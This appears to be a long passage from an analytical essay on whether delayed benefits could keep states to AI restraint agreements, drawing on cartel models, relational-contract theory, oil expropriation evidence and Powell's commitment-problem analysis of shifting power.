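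Suppose two firms in a cartel each earn 10 in a normal year and 20 in a boom, and both kinds of year are equally likely. A firm that cheats also takes the other's share for one year, but a permanent price war then leaves both with nothing. At a discount factor of 0.55, the future profits a cheating firm gives up are worth about 18. That is more than the 10 it gains by cheating in a normal year, but less than the 20 it gains in a boom. If the firms cut their prices in booms until each earns 15.7, the gain from cheating in a boom equals the loss from the price war, and the cartel survives.

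Rotemberg and Saloner found support for the theory in the American railroads of the 1880s and the car industry of the 1950s, where price wars broke out when demand was high. They were surprised to find that cement prices also tended to be low in good times, because the industry had a reputation for price wars in recessions.

A recipient can have its own temporary boom, for example if it can buy advanced chips this year but expects a ban next year. Suppose breakout is worth 150 this year and 100 in every later year. The smallest sufficient benefit is 150 − 0.9 × 100 = 60 this year and 10 a year after that. If the payoff instead rises to 150 next year and stays there, the recipient needs nothing this year and 15 a year afterwards. The provider must therefore give much more immediately when the opportunity is brief than when a rise of the same size is permanent.

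In real business cycles, demand is partly predictable. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) allows for this and finds that the gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but that firms find it hardest to cooperate in a recession, when a price war would cost them little. At the same level of demand, the cartel's price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. Expected growth makes cooperation more valuable because a firm that cheats gives up a share of a larger future market. If profits grow 10% a year, a firm with an annual discount factor of 0.9 values a fixed share of them as if profits were constant and its discount factor were 0.99.

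This is encouraging for AI bargains only up to a point. In the simplest cartel models, a cheat gains for one period and then earns nothing, so growth only increases what it gives up by cheating. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* studies firms that are too small to serve the whole market alone. These firms still make money during a price war, and more when demand is rising, so growth can reduce what a cheat loses. A recipient that breaks out seems closer to this case, because it may keep its AI programme and profit from it for decades. Growth in AI's value therefore helps hold the bargain together only if the benefits grow enough to offset the rise in what the recipient could gain outside it.

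Growth can also bring in newcomers. Vasconcelos (2008), in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, modelled two established firms and a third that joins when the market is large enough. The first two might be unable to cooperate before the third arrived, even if all three could cooperate perfectly afterwards, because a price war delays the newcomer and so costs them less. When the market grew extremely fast, cooperation held both before and after the third firm's arrival. This reason for breakdown does not apply neatly to states, but if a third country built frontier AI, the recipient's restraint would probably be worth less to the provider, and the joint surplus would shrink.

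### When no later round follows

In all these models, whoever cheats still has to deal with the others afterwards, but that may not be true of AI. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival can effectively resist the state that holds it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give one state such a lead, turning a world without a ruler into a hierarchy. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, points out that other countries could not hold such a state to treaties it had signed earlier. They also could not punish it for breaking a restraint agreement.

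Patience may even increase the temptation to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that rivals who understand each other perfectly may still fight, because settling means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage. Suppose two rivals split 10 a year equally and each spends 2 a year on arms, so each keeps 3. If they fight, both get nothing this year, but the winner gets all 10 every year after that and no longer needs arms. With even odds of winning, each rival's expected payoff from fighting is 5 a year from next year on. Fighting beats settling at any discount factor above 0.6. At 0.9, fighting has a present value of 45 and settling has a present value of 30.

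*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) reports a laboratory test of this. Participants chose between a certain payment and a risky conflict, and they chose conflict more often when the experimenters made the game more likely to continue. The result shows that a long future doesn't guarantee cooperation when the winner can remove the loser from the game. It doesn't show that patient states can never keep a restraint agreement, because the experiment compared open conflict with an armed peace in which neither side could commit to disarm.

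The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes two writers who apply the argument to AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, writing in 2024, expected any arms control agreement near superintelligence to be very unstable, because a few months' delay might leave a state behind for good. Hunter Ash argues that if a country secretly builds such a system and switches it on, its rival has no time to build one in response. The essay replies that a high enough risk of disaster for the winner changes the incentives.

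Whether a breakout would be decisive is far from settled. Delaney puts the chance above 50% for a country that alone develops superintelligence, while a commenter on the same article who had looked into the question puts it below 10%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that AI able to defeat today's systems might not defeat systems only slightly behind it. They add that armies would still need large numbers of weapons, which are hard to produce quickly because robotics is progressing slowly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, likewise argues that the size of the lead matters and that a week's lead would not bring supremacy. But Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes a route that needs no weapons, in which the leading country's economy grows until it dwarfs all the others.

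In an asymmetric bargain, a recipient that starts well behind would also have to overtake a provider that is still advancing, so a decisive breakout seems more plausible in a mutual pause, though even there it is not assured. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a follower that secretly advances through a 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches AI better than top human experts first, in month 39.6.

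The incentive constraint still applies despite the objection, because the recipient compares V(t) with D(t) before it acts. D(t) no longer includes any penalty that would follow a successful breakout, so the chance of success matters most. Suppose a decisive breakout gains the recipient 2,000 and a failed attempt loses it 50. Benefits worth 100 deter a breakout if its chance of success is below about 7%, and benefits worth 400 deter one below about 22%. When the payoff is this large, the provider may spend much less by reducing the chance of success than by matching the payoff with benefits.

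Punishment still works if it comes early enough. Gan's model has no penalties after a breakout has succeeded, and the other side can answer a secret advance only by restarting its own programme within the *response window*, while it still has time to avoid losing its position. With illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout and 1 for an open race, a 32% chance of discovery in time makes cheating no better than complying. A state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a rival that could not survive even one successful breakout would want a much higher chance of discovery than is needed to remove the incentive to cheat.

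## Why do self-enforcing contracts pay late?

Benefits that start small and grow are an example of *backloading*, which means moving a party's rewards to later dates so that it has more to lose by defecting now. Backloading can help even when the temptation to defect never changes. Much of the theory began with the study of ordinary jobs.

### Wages that rise with experience

Experienced workers sometimes earn more than newer colleagues who are just as productive. In papers from 1979 and 1981, the economist Edward Lazear explained this as a way to discourage cheating. The employer pays workers less than they produce early in their careers and more than they produce later. A worker caught loafing loses the job and the high wages still to come, so steeply rising pay can make sense even if productivity never rises.

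If this is right, delayed pay should be less common where an employer can easily see whether employees are working. Hutchens (1987), in *A Test of Lazear's Theory of Delayed Payment Contracts*, tested that prediction with American survey data by looking at jobs made up of repetitive tasks. By the same reasoning, a provider that could monitor every large data centre in the recipient's territory would have less need to delay rewards.

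Huck, Seltzer and Wallace, in *Deferred Compensation and Gift Exchange*, found strong evidence from a three-period laboratory experiment that delayed pay made participants work harder. Participants supplied the best effort for the wages on offer about 70% of the time.

Rising pay deters shirking less well at the start of a job. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, show that it is not a perfect substitute for a bond that the worker posts on the first day. A new worker has not yet built up a "trust fund", their term for what a worker would lose if dismissed for shirking. A state that has just joined a restraint agreement would be in a similar position.

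*A Theory of Wage Dynamics* (Harris and Holmstrom, 1982) gives a different explanation for rising wages. In its model, nobody knows at first how able a worker is, and workers dislike risk, so firms insure them. The wage never falls, and it rises only when the worker's market value exceeds it. Raises that follow improvements in the outside option are close to what a restraint agreement needs. But a worker whose market value has risen is also producing more, which helps to pay for the raise, whereas a recipient that gets better at building AI does not automatically give the provider more to share.

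### Why a later reward buys more effort now

Ray's *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (2002) shows that backloading follows from a single difference between a principal and an agent who make a series of agreements. The agent can break the current agreement, while the principal has to honour it but can refuse to deal with the agent afterwards. In an AI bargain, the provider is the principal and the recipient is the agent, whose service is restraint.

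Ray's main example is a job. Each year a worker does an amount of work h, which produces h of output and costs the worker e(h) in effort. The employer pays a wage w, so the employer gains h − w and the worker gains w − e(h). The worker gets the wage first and can then shirk. The employer finds out at the end of the year, and from then on the worker gets only the outside option, worth v a year. If the terms are the same every year, the worker complies when

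(w − e(h)) / (1 − δ) ≥ w + δv / (1 − δ), or equivalently e(h) ≤ δ(w − v).

The worker keeps this year's wage either way, so only the wages of later years deter shirking.

Suppose the effort cost of h units of work is h²/2, the discount factor δ is 0.7 and the outside option v is 0.32. If the employer must offer the same terms every year, it makes the most profit by asking for 0.7 units of work and paying 0.67. Its profit is then 0.03 a year, which is worth 0.10 today. The efficient amount of work is 1, because up to that point extra work adds more to output than to the worker's effort cost.

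Now suppose the employer still pays 0.67 this year but promises about 0.905 in every later year. The worker has more to lose, so the employer can ask for 0.905 of work straight away. The employer gives up later profits, which were worth 0.07 today, and gets an extra 0.205 of output this year. The contract is now worth 0.235 to the employer, more than twice as much as before, and the worker is exactly as well off despite working harder. If the first wage were slightly higher, both would gain.

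Whenever the employer expects to profit in later years and the worker is doing less than the efficient amount, the employer can make the same improvement by promising the worker some of that future profit in return for more work today. A contract that doesn't do this is inefficient, since both sides could do better. The improvement stops being possible only when the employer has no future profit left to promise.

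### The initial phase and the mature phase

In this example the employer takes all its profit in the first year. A powerful employer would like to take more by cutting the first wage further, but a worker who cannot borrow may need pay that at least covers the cost of effort each year, in which case the changeover takes longer. The table shows an efficient contract of this kind with a discount factor of 0.5 and an outside option worth nothing.

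| Year | Work | Wage | Employer's profit that year | Value to the worker of the rest of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 onwards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ray calls years 1 to 3 the initial phase. The wage only just covers the cost of effort, and the worker stays because the pay will be higher later. In the mature phase, from year 4, the worker gets everything the job produces and the employer breaks even.

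Ray's main theorem generalises this pattern to every efficient self-enforcing sequence, meaning one that no other self-enforcing sequence could improve on for one party without hurting the other. After a finite number of periods, every such sequence continues in the way that is best for the agent. Bargaining power affects only how long this takes. An employer with strong bargaining power gets a long initial phase, while a worker with all the bargaining power starts in the mature phase, with no backloading. The theorem doesn't require money to be worth the same to both sides, and Ray's framework also covers lending and foreign investment under threat of expropriation.

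For AI, this suggests an agreement that starts with mild limits and modest benefits, then moves to stricter limits and larger benefits. Ray conjectures that in a larger group, the terms shift over time to favor the members who find it easiest to leave. Among states receiving benefits, those would be the ones with the best prospects of building frontier AI.

### When the outside option is better

In the mature phase the wage equals output, so the worker complies when δh − e(h) ≥ δv. With the discount factor back at 0.7 and effort still costing h²/2, the most work the contract can sustain is

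h = 0.7 + √(0.49 − 1.4v), up to a maximum of 1.

| Outside option v | Most work sustainable | Yearly gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.286 or less | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.32 | 0.905 | 0.495 |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.455 |
| More than 0.35 | No agreement | – |

When the worker's outside option is at most 0.286, the efficient amount of work is sustainable. The theorem about late payment does not apply in this range, because the parties can divide the gains in more than one way without any loss. Between 0.286 and 0.35, the agreement is sustainable only if it requires less work. Above 0.35, no agreement is sustainable because the worker would take the wage and shirk, even though cooperating would still yield 0.455 a year, well above the outside option. If a court could enforce the contract, cooperation would be worthwhile until the outside option reached 0.5.

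The gain shrinks only slightly until the agreement is close to ending. At 0.32 the parties still get 99% of the largest possible gain, but a further rise of just over 0.03 would end the agreement. By then the employer can't raise pay, because the worker already gets the whole output, so it can only ask for less work. Similarly, a provider already offering benefits equal to the full value it places on restraint would have to loosen the limits on the recipient's AI development, and past some point even that would fail.

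Checking more often raises the highest v at which the agreement holds. In this example the agreement fails once v exceeds half the discount factor, which covers the time it takes to discover shirking. If the employer checked and paid monthly, the same impatience would give a monthly discount factor of 0.97, and the agreement would hold until v reached about 0.485.

The table compares separate cases in which the outside option stays fixed forever. A single agreement is harder to sustain if the outside option rises over time. Suppose both sides know v will pass 0.35 for good in year 10. No agreement can hold from then on, so the worker has nothing to lose by shirking in year 9. That removes the reason to cooperate in year 8, and so on back to the first year. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023) point out in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* that this is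 the standard result for a repeated game with a known end, yet people in experiments often cooperate early. One explanation is that each player is unsure what kind of person the other is.

An uncertain date does less harm, but it still weakens the contract. To model political instability, Fahn and colleagues multiply the discount factor by the chance that the relationship continues. If there is a 10% chance each year that v will jump above 0.35 for good, the discount factor falls from 0.7 to 0.63 and the limit on v falls to 0.315. So the contract at 0.32, which is almost fully efficient in the table, could not hold even before the jump. This assumes that a worker who leaves before the jump does no better after it than one who stayed. A state that broke out early might have a head start, which would make the bargain even more fragile.

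### If the setting keeps changing

Ray's principal and agent face the same choices every year, so the terms of their agreement can eventually stop changing. If the payoff from breakout keeps growing, the reason for paying late remains, but the agreement may never reach a mature phase with constant benefits.

Economists have studied self-enforcing contracts under changing conditions, but mostly when the changes are temporary. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) models a market wage that fluctuates at random and a contract that either side can leave. For each market wage, both sides will accept a range of contract wages. The contract wage stays the same while it is within the current range, and otherwise moves by the smallest amount that brings it back in. A provider following this rule would keep benefits constant through small changes in the breakout payoff and raise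 them only when the recipient would otherwise leave.

In Thomas and Worrall's *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints* (2010), the payoff from leaving also fluctuates, and neither side can commit. Backloading still occurs, but for at most one of the two parties. The contract eventually reaches a phase in which the terms depend on current conditions and no longer on the date. Because all conditions in the model can recur, it could describe a recipient whose access to foreign chips opens and closes with each change of government in the supplying country, but not AI that becomes more capable and stays that way.

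Kwon (2016) shows in *Relational contracts in a persistent environment* that offering the same terms every year is no longer optimal when good or bad conditions tend to persist. Persistence is closer to the AI case, though it still differs from a lasting upward trend.

In *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025), a principal pays an expert to train a novice who will take over some of the expert's business. Every lesson permanently lowers what the expert can earn without the payments, but it also increases the combined gain of the principal and the expert. No one can assume that the combined gain from a restraint agreement will keep growing in this way. The principal and the expert also choose how much training takes place each period. A leader that keeps developing AI only partly controls how fast the recipient's temptation grows, because it does not control the price of chips or the research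 that other countries publish.

The payment itself can increase what the recipient would gain by leaving. In *Dynamic relational contracts under complete information* (Thomas and Worrall, 2018), each party can take more by leaving when the other has invested more. If the parties dislike risk, it can be best to keep one party's investment inefficiently low so that the other has less reason to leave. Advanced chips raise the same problem because they benefit a recipient that complies but also make a breakout easier. A provider might therefore have good reason to supply fewer chips than the recipient could productively use.

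Evidence from real markets supports the basic mechanism. Fahn and colleagues report that among Rwandan coffee mills, more competition led to fewer and less productive informal agreements. When political unrest suddenly reduced the value of future trade for Kenyan flower exporters, relationships of intermediate age kept up more trade than new or old ones, so a long record of cooperation did not guarantee resilience. These firms' opportunities changed over months or a few years, and none of the firms had an outside option that multiplied year after year.

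A competing provider could also improve a recipient's outside option. Ray considers agents who can leave one principal and find another. Leaving is less attractive if the new relationship also starts with a poorly rewarded phase, because the agent has to go through that phase again. So China would find it hard to attract a recipient well into an American bargain if its own offer were similarly backloaded. A Chinese offer of capable models with no waiting period would be more tempting.

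### If the principal can break its promise

The employer in Ray's model pays before the work and cannot take the wage back. A provider likewise cannot take back money it transfers in advance. But it can withdraw model access on any day of the agreement, and it could refuse to pay a reward for a year of restraint after the year is over.

If payment comes after the work, the employer is the one tempted to cheat. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) sets out a bound due to the economist Jonathan Levin. The difference between the largest and smallest bonus that an employer can credibly promise is at most

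δ / (1 − δ) × (s − s̄),

where s is the total yearly gain to both parties from the relationship and s̄ is what they would get apart. With an outside option of 0.32 in the earlier example, the bound is 2.33 × (0.495 − 0.32), or about 0.41. That is exactly the cost of doing 0.905 of work, so a bonus paid afterwards can sustain as much work as a wage paid in advance.

An employer that promises a bonus after the work is done must expect future profits of its own for the promise to be credible. If it breaks even in every later year, as in Ray's mature phase, it loses nothing by refusing the bonus and ending the relationship. A restraint agreement that rewards the recipient in arrears therefore can't give the recipient the entire surplus, even though Ray's theorem suggests doing so.

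In a mutual pause, both states can cheat, so the joint surplus has to be large enough to deter both from cheating at once. Promising more of it to one state can leave the other with too little reason to stay.

### If there is too little time

Backloading also requires a recipient patient enough to wait. Ray notes a result by Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner that when two parties discount the future differently, an efficient arrangement rewards the impatient one before the patient one. If the recipient is the impatient one, this conflicts with the need to pay it late, and Ray leaves open which effect is stronger. A government facing an election in two years might insist on visible benefits now, although those benefits will do little to keep its successor in the agreement.

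Even a patient recipient may doubt that the relationship will last. In the table of the initial and mature phases, the worker gets no net reward before year 4. If the relationship has a 20% chance of ending each year, the later rewards are worth only 0.33 to the worker in year 3. That year's work costs the worker 0.5, so the worker shirks.

An AI bargain could end in this way if one country gained a decisive lead, or if the provider became so strong that it no longer feared a breakout and stopped rewarding restraint. A recipient that expected either to happen within a few years would want most of its reward at the start. The provider could hand over money or chips early, but the recipient would keep them if it left, so they would not deter it from leaving.

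## Has late payment kept governments to their bargains?

An oil company spends heavily on a field before it earns anything, and it cannot move the wells. Once they are producing, the host government can seize the field, which is called *expropriation*. An international centre rules on investment disputes, but it cannot make governments pay more compensation than they are willing to.

So oil contracts between companies and governments have to be self-enforcing, much like an AI restraint agreement. The host government corresponds to the recipient, because it collects taxes from the company for as long as it doesn't seize the field. The company corresponds to the provider, and seizure to breakout. Oil companies also keep detailed records, so economists can check whether the two sides delay rewards when nobody enforces the contract.

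### A model of seizure

*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) models a company that invests in a country every year and a government that can confiscate the output. If the government does so, the company never invests there again. The government therefore refrains from confiscating only if this year's taxes, plus the discounted value of all later taxes, are worth at least as much as this year's output.

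Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, add the possibility that someone enforces the contract. When the government tries to seize the output, a court or a foreign military power upholds the contract with probability e. An investment of I brings in revenue of 2√I, T is this year's tax, and V(t+1) is the value of all taxes from next year on. The government complies when

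δ × V(t+1) ≥ (1 − e) × (2√I − T).

The right-hand side is the company's revenue after tax, multiplied by the chance that a seizure succeeds. If e is 1, seizure never works, so the government has no reason to try it. If e is 0, the condition is the same as Thomas and Worrall's.

The table shows the contract that earns the company the most when nobody enforces it. The discount factor is 0.8, the efficient investment is 1, and the tax is constant once it starts.

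| Year | Investment | Revenue the government could seize | Tax | Value to the government of this year's and all later taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.31 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.64 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 4 onwards | 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 2.05 |

The government collects nothing for three years, yet in each of those years it does exactly as well by waiting as by seizing. This contract is worth 3.61 to the company at the start. If the company had to offer the same terms every year, its best contract would be worth 3.2.

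If a foreign power can stop seizures 80% of the time, the company reaches the efficient investment in year 2 and needs to pay only 0.1 a year, starting in year 3. With weaker enforcement, the government gets more money but gets it later.

The company delays its investment as well as its taxes. It invests little at first, which limits how much the government can seize, much as an AI provider might limit the chips it supplies.

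### After the gunboats left

For much of the twentieth century, the United States, Britain and France used force or the threat of it to protect their companies abroad. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the United States and Britain restricted its oil exports and in 1953 backed the coup that removed its prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Decolonisation and opposition to the Vietnam War later made such interventions harder to defend. From 1967, the three powers intervened militarily about once a year, down from about 2.4 times. Expropriations across all industries then rose from around 15 a year to 40.

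Paltseva and colleagues used this change to test the model. Their data cover 7,450 oil and gas fields in 75 countries, owned by 144 firms, that began production between 1960 and 1999. They counted how many years each field took to produce 66% of its first 35 years' output. The average was about 14 years in countries with strong institutions, meaning effective limits on executive power, and 16 years in countries with weak ones.

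For fields that started between 1960 and 1980, Paltseva and colleagues measured how much the gap between weak and strong countries changed after 1967. They compared the change for American, British and French firms with the change for firms from other rich countries, because those firms had less military protection to lose. Simply comparing fields before and after 1967 could confuse the loss of protection with changes in technology or the oil market.

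The gap widened by about four years for the American, British and French firms, and by half a year for the others, too little to distinguish from zero. Stricter controls for differences between firms, countries and years reduce the estimated extra delay for the formerly protected firms to about two years. The other firms were already delaying production in weak countries before 1967, so the formerly protected firms seem to have adopted the practice of companies that could not count on a navy. The oil price shock of 1973–74 cannot have started the increase, because the delay jumped in 1971.

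The evidence for delayed taxes is weaker, which matters because taxes more closely resemble the benefits under an AI agreement. The first tax payment came about five years later for the formerly protected firms, but also about three years later for the others. In the stricter comparison, the extra delay was 2.7 years, with a standard error almost as large. Something other than the loss of military protection may explain much of the delay.

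Governments in countries with weak institutions also gained about 20 percentage points in their share of oil profits, relative to those in countries with strong ones. Their share rose even under contracts that the American, British and French firms had signed before 1967. When governments became freer to seize fields, paying them later was not enough, and the firms had to pay more under existing deals. A provider whose recipient becomes better able to build frontier AI should probably also expect a demand for more under their existing deal.

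The delay was costly, but it is hard to say how costly. In January 2026, Paltseva and colleagues estimated that each country lost more than $1 billion of revenue a year. By March, they had reduced the figure to a quarter of a billion dollars, "largely offset" by the governments' higher share, though they still put the delay at two to four years. A fourfold revision in two months suggests that the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions.

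The process also seems to work in reverse. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and later Qatar allowed in American troops. Paltseva and colleagues found that fields started just after the troops arrived produced their oil sooner than fields started just before, and that the governments' share of the profits fell. Evidence from three countries is thin, but both changes are in the direction the model predicts.

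### Did late payment prevent seizures?

Paltseva and colleagues measured how much production and taxes were delayed, but did not test whether governments were less likely to seize fields with more delay, so the delay may not have made seizure any less likely. Their sample also leaves out fields that operated for less than 20 years or never made a surplus, so it can't be used to estimate how often such bargains failed. Other bargains were never made. The number of extraction licences grew at a similar rate in both groups of countries until 1967, but the groups then diverged, and more new fields eventually started in countries with strong institutions.

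Most foreign investors kept their property. According to figures collected by Thomas and Worrall, foreign owners lost at least 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries to expropriation or forced sales between 1960 and 1976. These made up 4.4% of foreign-owned firms in those countries by book value. By another estimate, governments seized nearly 20% of all foreign assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972, but Cuba accounts for most of that.

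Late payment may partly explain the low figure, but many governments also lacked the skills to run what they might have seized. Thomas and Worrall (1990) reported no major expropriations after 1978. They suggested that a glut of raw materials had made foreign property less worth seizing, and that host countries had become more willing to share the risk of losses with companies.

Some companies deliberately held back part of their investment. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical firms invested in stages, even though this was less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer when a government demanded more. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme, and later resumed it in six stages. "We want to make sure the incentives are still there," an executive explained. An AI provider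 could likewise release models or computing power in stages, as long as each new stage was worth waiting for.

Withholding future rewards deters a government only while it still has something to lose. In 1962, the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any country that expropriated American property and did not settle promptly. The United States used it once, against Sri Lanka in 1963, after it nationalised American companies' oil distribution facilities. Sri Lanka responded by nationalising almost all the other petroleum marketing facilities, since it had already lost the aid. Ending every benefit at the first breach is the strongest threat a provider can make, but carrying it out could turn a small violation into a full breakout.

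### When the prize jumps

A sudden rise in the oil price is the closest parallel in this record to a sudden rise in the breakout payoff. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that governments between 1960 and 2006 were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. An earlier version, which they summarised in a VoxEU column, covered 73 nationalisations up to 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when prices were at historic highs, and nationalisations almost disappeared when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s.

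Governments again forced foreign oil companies to give up stakes in projects when prices were high in the 2000s. Russia's Gazprom took a majority stake in Shell's Sakhalin-2 field in December 2006, after a state agency threatened to withdraw the licence. In June 2007, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had to abandon investments worth billions in Venezuela, while BP, Chevron, Total and Statoil gave up their controlling interests there.

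A high price can quickly undo the contract in the table. If the price doubles for one year after year 4, the government can seize revenue of 4. Its later taxes are still worth only 1.64, so it keeps to the contract only if that year's tax rises to 2.36, almost six times the usual amount. The company could afford this, because it would still make slightly more than in a normal year.

In practice, a company and a government may not be able to agree on such a tax. Guriev and his co-authors consider taxes that rise automatically with the oil price, which would let a government benefit from a boom without driving companies away. But they point out that such a contract needs an outside enforcer, and the government is enforcing a contract to which it is also a party. In their model, governments sometimes seize oil fields when prices are high, even though both sides could have gained by carrying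 on.

The contract can survive a permanent price rise more easily. If the oil price doubles for good and the government's tax revenue doubles with it, complying and seizing both become twice as valuable, so the government has no new reason to seize the field. The company can pay the higher taxes from its oil revenue, since it sells the same oil that the government is tempted to take.

There is also a limit to how fast late payment can raise the value of complying. In the first three years of the contract, the taxes still to come become 25% more valuable each year, the most that a discount factor of 0.8 allows. The company keeps the prize from growing faster than this by choosing how fast to invest. An AI provider cannot control the breakout payoff in this way. The record of oil contracts contains no example of late rewards keeping a government to its bargain when the prize multiplied within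 a few years and stayed large.

### What a government keeps after it leaves

In Thomas and Worrall's model, a government that seizes a project gets one year's output and then nothing, because it cannot run the project without the company. They note that if it could, even with worse technology, the value of doing so would add to its gain from seizing. They say this would not change the analysis qualitatively, but it can change the numbers a great deal. In the example, a government that could earn 0.3 a year on its own would need taxes of at least 0.64 a year, instead of 0.4, to leave a fully developed field alone. If it could earn more than 0.8 a year, no contract would hold, even though cooperation produces a surplus of 1 a year.

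A state that broke out successfully would keep its AI programme. It might need foreign chips for some time, but it would depend on other countries much less than a government that had seized an oil field and still needed foreign engineers and capital. Nuclear programmes are closer to AI in this respect, because a state also keeps its nuclear know-how after a deal collapses.

Oil also has no equivalent of a decisive breakout. A government that nationalised its fields could still face retaliation from oil companies or foreign powers, and according to Guriev and his co-authors, past expropriations reduced countries' output and national income. Oil contracts therefore cannot show whether late rewards would keep a state to its bargain if it expected to escape such losses permanently.

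## Will the provider keep paying?

An oil company has a reason to keep paying taxes as long as the government could seize its wells. An AI provider, by contrast, may lose its reason to provide benefits, because it gains nothing by rewarding a recipient that has fallen too far behind to build frontier AI. A recipient that expects this will not count on benefits promised for later years, and may break out while it still can.

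### When power shifts too fast

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same problem behind coups, civil wars and wars between states. In one of his examples, taken from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the poor majority governs a country, and a coup costs the rich too much except during an economic crisis. Several years of low taxes would be enough to buy them off. But the crisis will probably be over next year, and once the threat of a coup has passed, the government will want to raise taxes again. The rich expect this, so they launch the coup during the crisis, even though it destroys wealth that the two sides could have shared.

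Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), shows how to calculate when such a bargain fails. Suppose that a provider and a recipient can divide 10 a year for as long as they keep their agreement. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 100. The recipient could secure 60 for itself by breaking out this year. The provider is gaining power, and next year it will be able to secure 70 whatever the recipient does. It will not keep any promise that leaves it with less than that, so from next year on the recipient can expect at most 30. Even if it also gets all of this year's 10, waiting is worth no more than

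10 + 0.9 × (100 − 70) = 37.

The recipient therefore breaks out. If the provider will be able to secure only 35 next year, waiting can be worth up to 10 + 0.9 × (100 − 35) = 68.5, and a deal is possible. A deal stops being possible once the amount the provider will be able to secure next year exceeds about 44.

Write P(t) and R(t) for what the provider and the recipient can each secure alone in year t, and T for the value of everything they could divide. Powell's condition is that the bargain must fail if

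δ × P(t+1) − P(t) > T − P(t) − R(t).

The left side is the provider's gain in power over one year, and the right side is what the two gain by cooperating. If a breakout would destroy 10 of the 100, the provider can secure 30 this year. Its power then rises by 0.9 × 70 − 30 = 33, while cooperation saves only 10. The provider would promise the recipient 60 to prevent the breakout, but it cannot make the promise believable.

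The same shift does less damage if it happens slowly. Suppose the provider's position improves from 30 to 70, and the recipient's worsens from 60 to 20, in equal steps. If this takes five years, the recipient can get at most 58.7 by staying, just short of the 60 it needs. If it takes six years, the recipient can get up to 62.6, and the bargain can hold.

To reach 60, though, the recipient has to collect nearly the whole 10 in each of the first six years and about 3 a year after that, which is the opposite of backloading. In this example, providing benefits early doesn't tempt the recipient to break out, because the payoff from doing so falls along with the benefits still to come.

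The earlier models of unchanging jobs and oil fields could not show this problem because, as Powell proves, his condition never holds when the two sides face the same situation every year. He doubted that the condition explains many wars, since differences in economic growth seemed to shift military power too slowly, though he admitted that realistic numbers were hard to find. AI might shift power faster. If a provider went from a modest lead to an overwhelming one within a year or two, its situation would be much closer to the example where the arrangement fails than to the one where it lasts.

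The recipient may also weaken itself by complying. Powell discusses bargains over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights, where each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. James Fearon had shown that such bargains need not end in war if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, but a sudden jump can make them break down. In Powell's version, war destroys a fixed share of what is at stake. If that share is a fifth, a single concession would have to raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to cause a breakdown. An AI programme is also a source of power, so a recipient would have reason to dismantle its laboratories in stages, if at all.

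A state that expects to lose its bargaining power may have good reason to break out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that states have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. It adds that states might not react this way to AI, because policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction.

### Paying in technology

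In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a provider that offers technology as the benefit. Two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time, and one starts ahead. In each period, both decide whether to do research. Research sometimes leads to a discovery and sometimes causes an accident, which hurts both states equally. At the end of the period, the leader can share any of the knowledge that the laggard lacks.

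At some point a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be. In every later period, the state that reached it first gets a prize and the other suffers a loss. Neither state can take any further action. The table lists the values in Stafford and Trager's main example.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
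| Cost of one period's research | 1 |
| Chance that it produces a discovery | 40% |
| Expected harm to each state from accidents in one state's research | 0.25 per period |
| Benefit of a discovery to a state that alone has it | 0.9 per period |
| Benefit to each state if both have it | 0.45 per period |
| Chance that a discovery at the frontier is transformative AI | 10% |
| Winner's prize | 1 per period |
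| Loser's loss | 4 per period |
| Discount factor | 0.95 |

The two states can avoid a race by agreeing that the laggard does no research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one. This keeps the gap between them the same. The only thing enforcing the deal is the threat that both will go back to racing and never cooperate again if the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research.

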